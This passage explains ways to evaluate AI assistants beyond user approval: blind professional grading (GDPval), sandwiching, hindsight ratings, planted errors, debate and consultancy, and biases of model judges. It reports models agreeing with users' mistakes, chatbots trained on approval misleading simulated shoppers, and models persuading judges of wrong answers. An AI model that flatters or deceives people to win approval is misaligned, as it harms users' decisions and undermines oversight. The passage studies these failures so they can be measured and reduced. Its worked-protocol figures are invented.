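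The main difficulty with this design is finding an outcome that researchers can score and that also matters to the user. This is possible for a quiz but not for a wedding speech. Even a precise score can mislead, as when scores on the Air Force Academy's calculus exam failed to predict results in later courses.

### Blind grading by professionals

Much professional work has no answer key, so someone who knows the field has to grade it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a test OpenAI built for such work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the source files and a finished version. For a public set of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the models' work with the human version, without labels showing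 which was which.

These graders had not talked to the model, so it had no chance to agree with or compliment them. They could also check the work against the source files. They often preferred the human version because Gemini and Grok models had ignored data in those files or promised documents they didn't provide.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its work rated at least as good as the human version. That result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on professional tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

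GDPval's graders often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

which came to 70.8 percent. Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50 percent of the time. If both graders independently chose the human version 70 percent of the time, they would agree in 58 percent of cases without having noticed anything about the particular work. So one grader's verdict is weak evidence, but averages can still be precise. Each model produced three versions of all 220 tasks, and three people graded each version, for 1,980 comparisons in total.

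Grading one model takes many comparisons, which makes it expensive. A grader's first comparison on a task took an average of 109 minutes, worth about $86 at typical wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would cost around $170,000.

Even with the labels removed, some graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes or Claude by its use of the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the grades. Claude did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers gave it extra instructions, mostly about checking its formatting. Rewarding formatting may be fair for a slide deck, where layout is part of the job, but a grader who can't check every figure in a spreadsheet may also take tidiness as a sign that the figures are correct.

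The design also removes the user's difficulty in explaining what she needs. A professional who wrote the spare-room question would have put the woman's employment status in the file. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval therefore measures how well a model does a well-described job. A company whose customers write short, vague requests would need to test models on those requests separately.

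A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a dangerous mistake. Other professionals re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker, but about 3 percent of the time they rated it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

### Non-experts in the middle

*Sandwiching* tests whether people can get reliable help from an AI model on something they don't understand well. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary users and experts. Non-experts work with the model and cannot consult the experts, who judge the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then check how well they did.

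Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with an answer key instead of experts. One group answered difficult exam questions with a chatbot's help. Another had five minutes to answer each question about stories of around 5,000 words, so they had to rely on the chatbot to find the relevant passages.

| Measure | Exam questions | Story questions |
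|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Accuracy of the model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy of people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimated accuracy of experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Confidence of people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Confidence of people with the model | 80% | 75% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, so they were evidently correcting some of its mistakes. On the exam questions, their confidence rose by 26 points and their accuracy by only 18, which took them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the story questions, they had been so underconfident at first that their confidence ended up about right.

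Bowman and colleagues also combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Among the combined answers with the highest possible confidence, 19 percent were wrong on the exam and 12 percent on the stories. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to check it. They would probably have approved of the AI's help in these cases.

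The answer key also prevented the model from getting a better grade just by being agreeable. Participants reported that it usually accepted their corrections, which helped when they were right, but that it also went along with their misunderstandings. Some learned to ask about each possible answer in a new conversation and look for contradictions.

Unlike ordinary users, these participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. The study was small, with five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because those two did so well alone (84 and 89 percent) that they no longer counted as non-experts. Other teams can repeat the design cheaply if they have an answer key, but for open-ended advice they would have to pay experts. The method stops working when no expert knows more than the model.

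### Ratings from both sides

Researchers can also ask both the user and an outsider to rate the same help, as Lee and colleagues did in their evaluation framework, HALIE.

In one of their tasks, 39 people edited models' summaries of news articles. They found TextDavinci more helpful than TextBabbage (4.20 against 3.40 out of 5) and changed fewer words in its summaries (about 12 against 16). But outsiders who read a sample of the unedited summaries judged 89 percent of TextBabbage's consistent with the article, compared with 65 percent of TextDavinci's.

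The users and the outside readers could both be right. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the articles, which makes a false statement less likely but may leave the user more to rewrite. The models also received each user's earlier edits, and users had to change less of TextDavinci's work as the session went on. An outsider who read one summary at a time couldn't have noticed this. But a user in a hurry could easily miss that a summary contradicted the article.

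Comparing the user's rating with outsiders' ratings doesn't remove her biases from her rating, but it shows where to look for them. Finding out who is right takes a further step, such as checking the disputed summaries line by line. Collecting both kinds of rating also costs more than collecting either alone. Lee and colleagues, for example, had three outsiders assess each summary in their sample.

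### Rating again when the outcome is known

An evaluation can ask the user for a second rating after she learns how things turned out. She is still the judge, but she now has the information she lacked the first time. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, people rated two chatbots about equally at first, but more than a point apart once they knew whether their purchases met their needs.

Language models playing the customers supplied the ratings that trained both chatbots. When the simulated customers rated immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but their decisions got worse. Satisfaction and decisions both improved when the customers saw a simulated outcome before rating. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

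Liang and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways of valuing the same choice:

Value before the outcome = Σ b(s) × U(s)

Value after a simulated outcome = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one where the television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is what the choice is worth in that state. The customer's belief b(s) depends on what the chatbot told her, but the simulator's estimate P(s) doesn't, as long as the simulator never reads the conversation.

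Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and this one doesn't. If the chatbot persuades her that there is a 90 percent chance it does, she values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With a simulator that gives the wrong outcome 10 percent of the time, the expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, whatever the chatbot said. Even an imperfect simulator removes the reward for this kind of lie.

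In the experiment with real people, participants' first ratings were correlated with the quality of their decisions when they used the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Participants used the same scale and were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so whether a rating was informative depended on the assistant. A company that checks its star ratings against outcomes for one model therefore can't assume that the next model's ratings will mean the same thing.

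Ratings made in hindsight can still be wrong. In this experiment, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a participant the chatbot had talked out of buying a suitable television had no reason to lower her rating. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. A patient may recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice, so she can't tell from one result whether the advice was good.

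### Planted errors

Evaluators can estimate how often users notice failures by giving participants answers with known mistakes and recording whether anyone objects, as researchers did in the study of physicians' decisions about skin conditions. In the earlier example, assistant B's lead over A depended on d, the share of B's hidden failures that users caught, which this method can estimate.

Some people will object to anything, so a second group should see the same answer without the mistake. If h is the share who flag the flawed answer and f the share who flag the correct one, a simple estimate is

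d = (h − f) / (1 − f)

Suppose 55 percent of people flag the flawed version and 10 percent flag the correct one. Then d = 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, and B's approval rate would be 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 percent, still ahead of A's 70. The correction assumes that people who object to correct answers would have flagged the flawed one even without noticing the mistake.

The estimate applies only to the kind of mistake the researchers planted. Users may spot a wrong date more easily than a missing exception to a tax rule. People who expect planted errors will probably check more carefully than they would at home. Known-answer tasks, such as the sandwiching experiment, avoid the problem of choosing which mistakes to plant because the model makes its own, but the researchers have to wait for enough of them to occur. Planting a serious error in real medical or legal advice would be unethical, so participants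 should work on invented cases and be told about the mistake afterwards.

### An adviser who must argue one side

In a *consultancy* test, researchers assign an adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer and measure how often judges believe the adviser. The test deliberately lets the adviser pass information to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The adviser had read the story, but the judge could see only the passages the adviser chose to quote. A coin flip decided which of two answers the adviser had to defend. The adviser was a person in some sessions, often an experienced university debater, and GPT-4 in others.

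| Adviser | Judges accepted a correct answer | Judges accepted a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | about 88% | 40% | about 48 points |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points |

The 88 percent is an estimate from the judges' overall accuracy of 74 percent, assuming that people argued for each side equally often. The second column of percentages measures how often judges were persuaded of a wrong answer. GPT-4 was less convincing than people on both sides, but judges were better at telling when it was wrong. In 2023 it was bad at arguing for wrong answers, perhaps partly because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest.

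Judges also said how sure they were, and the researchers scored them with

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability a judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who said "50 percent" at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges who consulted a person scored −1.24 on average, so by this measure they would have done better not to listen. Confident mistakes were responsible for much of this. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, while being 95 percent sure of the right one scores about −0.07.

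In about half of the mistakes judges made with human advisers, they had failed to get the crucial evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. Ordinary users have the same difficulty when they can't see what an assistant left out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with language models as the advisers. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and chose the one that another model rated most persuasive. As this selection became stricter, a language model acting as judge became less accurate, because the selection helped advisers on the wrong side more than those on the right side. The selection used no answer key, so it resembles a company choosing among an assistant's possible replies by how much it predicts users will approve of them.

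A second adviser who argues the opposite case can reverse this effect. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 88 percent of the time with two opposing advisers and 78 percent with one. With two, selecting more persuasive advisers also made the model judge more accurate. Michael and colleagues found that a second adviser helped when the advisers were people (84 against 74 percent), but not when they were GPT-4. In both studies, software marked genuine quotations from the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this marking, the adviser on the wrong side could invent a different story.

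Consultancy exaggerates how often advice is wrong, because half the advice is wrong by design. Suppose an assistant is right 90 percent of the time and people respond to it as they did to the human advisers. Out of 100 answers, they would accept about 79 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so roughly 5 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong. The true figure could be higher, since people who expect an assistant to be right will probably question it less.

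### Outside judges have biases too

An outside judge doesn't share the user's wish to hear that she was right, but can still prefer long, polished or familiar work. Human outsiders also miss things that only the user knows. Language models are now the most common outside judges because they are fast and cheap, but they have their own weaknesses.

Language-model judges can be easier to mislead than people. In Khan and colleagues' test with a single adviser, model judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for human judges with the same kind of adviser. Replacing the user with a language model may therefore remove the effect of flattery but make the judge easier to persuade of a wrong answer. The models tested date from early 2024. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but an evaluator should test that before relying on them.

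Khan and colleagues also found that model judges were sensitive to the order and length of the arguments. They set strict word limits and had each debate judged twice, with the order reversed the second time. Reversing the order gives each side the advantage of going first once, but it doesn't correct for length, because the arguments are the same length in either order.

A judge may also favour models like itself. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval from GPT-5. It agreed with professional graders 65.7 percent of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time. If chance alone would give 50 percent, the grader achieved about three-quarters of the professionals' agreement beyond chance. The grader agreed with professionals less often on work by OpenAI's own strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for professional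 graders.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to grade GDPval tasks. The researchers hid the competitors' names, balanced their positions and gave the judge a list of grading criteria. They compared its verdicts with those of two models from other companies, and each pair of the three judges agreed 72.3 to 77.2 percent of the time. This agreement is useful evidence of consistency, but it doesn't measure agreement with professionals. Three models that all favor longer documents would agree with each other even when the shorter one is better.

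Checking a judge against known results helps, but the check has to include work from every assistant being compared. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of assistant C's good work and 20 percent of its bad work. If 60 percent of C's work is good, C's pass rate is 54 + 8 = 62 percent. Only half of assistant D's work is good, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge passes half of them, along with 90 percent of its good work. D's pass rate is 45 + 25 = 70 percent, higher than C's even though D is the worse assistant. An evaluator who had tested the judge only on C's work would not have expected this result.

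The factuality audit of arena answers and the database check in customer-service tests reduce this problem by basing the verdict on evidence outside the answer. Where no such evidence exists, evaluators can use judges with different weaknesses, such as a professional and models from two companies, and examine the cases where they disagree.

### A worked protocol

The following trial combines several of these designs to compare two medical-advice assistants, A and B. Its numbers are invented. Participants play patients from written cases, so nobody delays treatment because of bad advice.

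1. Before the trial, a panel of doctors agrees on the right decision for each case: call an ambulance, see a doctor soon or look after yourself.
2. The researchers randomly assign 300 people to A, B or an ordinary web search, with 100 in each group. Participants read their case and describe the symptoms in their own words, so the trial also tests whether an assistant asks about something they left out.
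3. Each participant makes a decision. Those who had an assistant then answer yes or no to the question "Did the assistant help you reach the right decision?" Nobody has told them the right answer yet. A separate question asks whether the conversation was pleasant.
4. Someone who doesn't know which group a participant was in compares the decision with the doctors' answer.
5. The researchers reveal the right answer, explain it and ask the same yes-or-no question again.

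The yes-or-no question puts approval and outcome on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. Subtracting 55 percent correct from an average of 4.2 stars would be meaningless. The separate question about pleasantness lets participants say that they enjoyed a conversation without claiming that it led to the right decision.

| Result per 100 participants (invented) | A | B | Web search |
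|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before learning the answer | 85 | 75 | – |
| Right decisions | 55 | 70 | 50 |
| Gap between approval and right decisions | +30 | +5 | – |
| Gain in right decisions over web search | +5 | +20 | – |
| Approval after learning the answer | 58 | 72 | – |

A company that looked only at the first row would choose A, although B led to more right decisions. With 100 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for B's lead in right decisions runs from about 2 to 28 points. The interval for A's gain over a web search runs from −9 to +19, so the trial doesn't show that A helped. The researchers should report these ranges because the groups are small.

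They should also show how approval and outcome combined for each person, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

| Participants per 100 (invented) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, right decision | 50 | 60 |
| Approved, wrong decision | 35 | 15 |
| Didn't approve, right decision | 5 | 10 |
| Didn't approve, wrong decision | 10 | 15 |

The gap is the second row minus the third, which is 35 − 5 = 30 for A and 15 − 10 = 5 for B. If 20 people had approved after a wrong decision and 20 had withheld approval after a right one, the gap would have been zero even though 40 people had misjudged the help. The share of wrong decisions that users approved is therefore also worth reporting. It is 35 out of 45 for A (78 percent) and 15 out of 30 for B (50 percent).

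Learning the right answer reduced A's approval by 27 points and B's by 3. Some participants may have blamed an assistant for their own mistake, or credited it with a lucky guess. A doctor could separate these cases by reading a sample of the conversations, with the assistants' names removed, and noting whether the advice was wrong, the participant left out a symptom, or the participant ignored good advice.

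The same protocol works for a coding assistant with a different outcome measure. Participants fix a fault in a program and say whether they think the job is done. The researchers then run a set of tests that neither the participants nor the assistant has seen, show the participants the results and ask them again. A few weeks later, another programmer who doesn't know which assistant helped could try to change the code, which would reveal problems that the tests missed.
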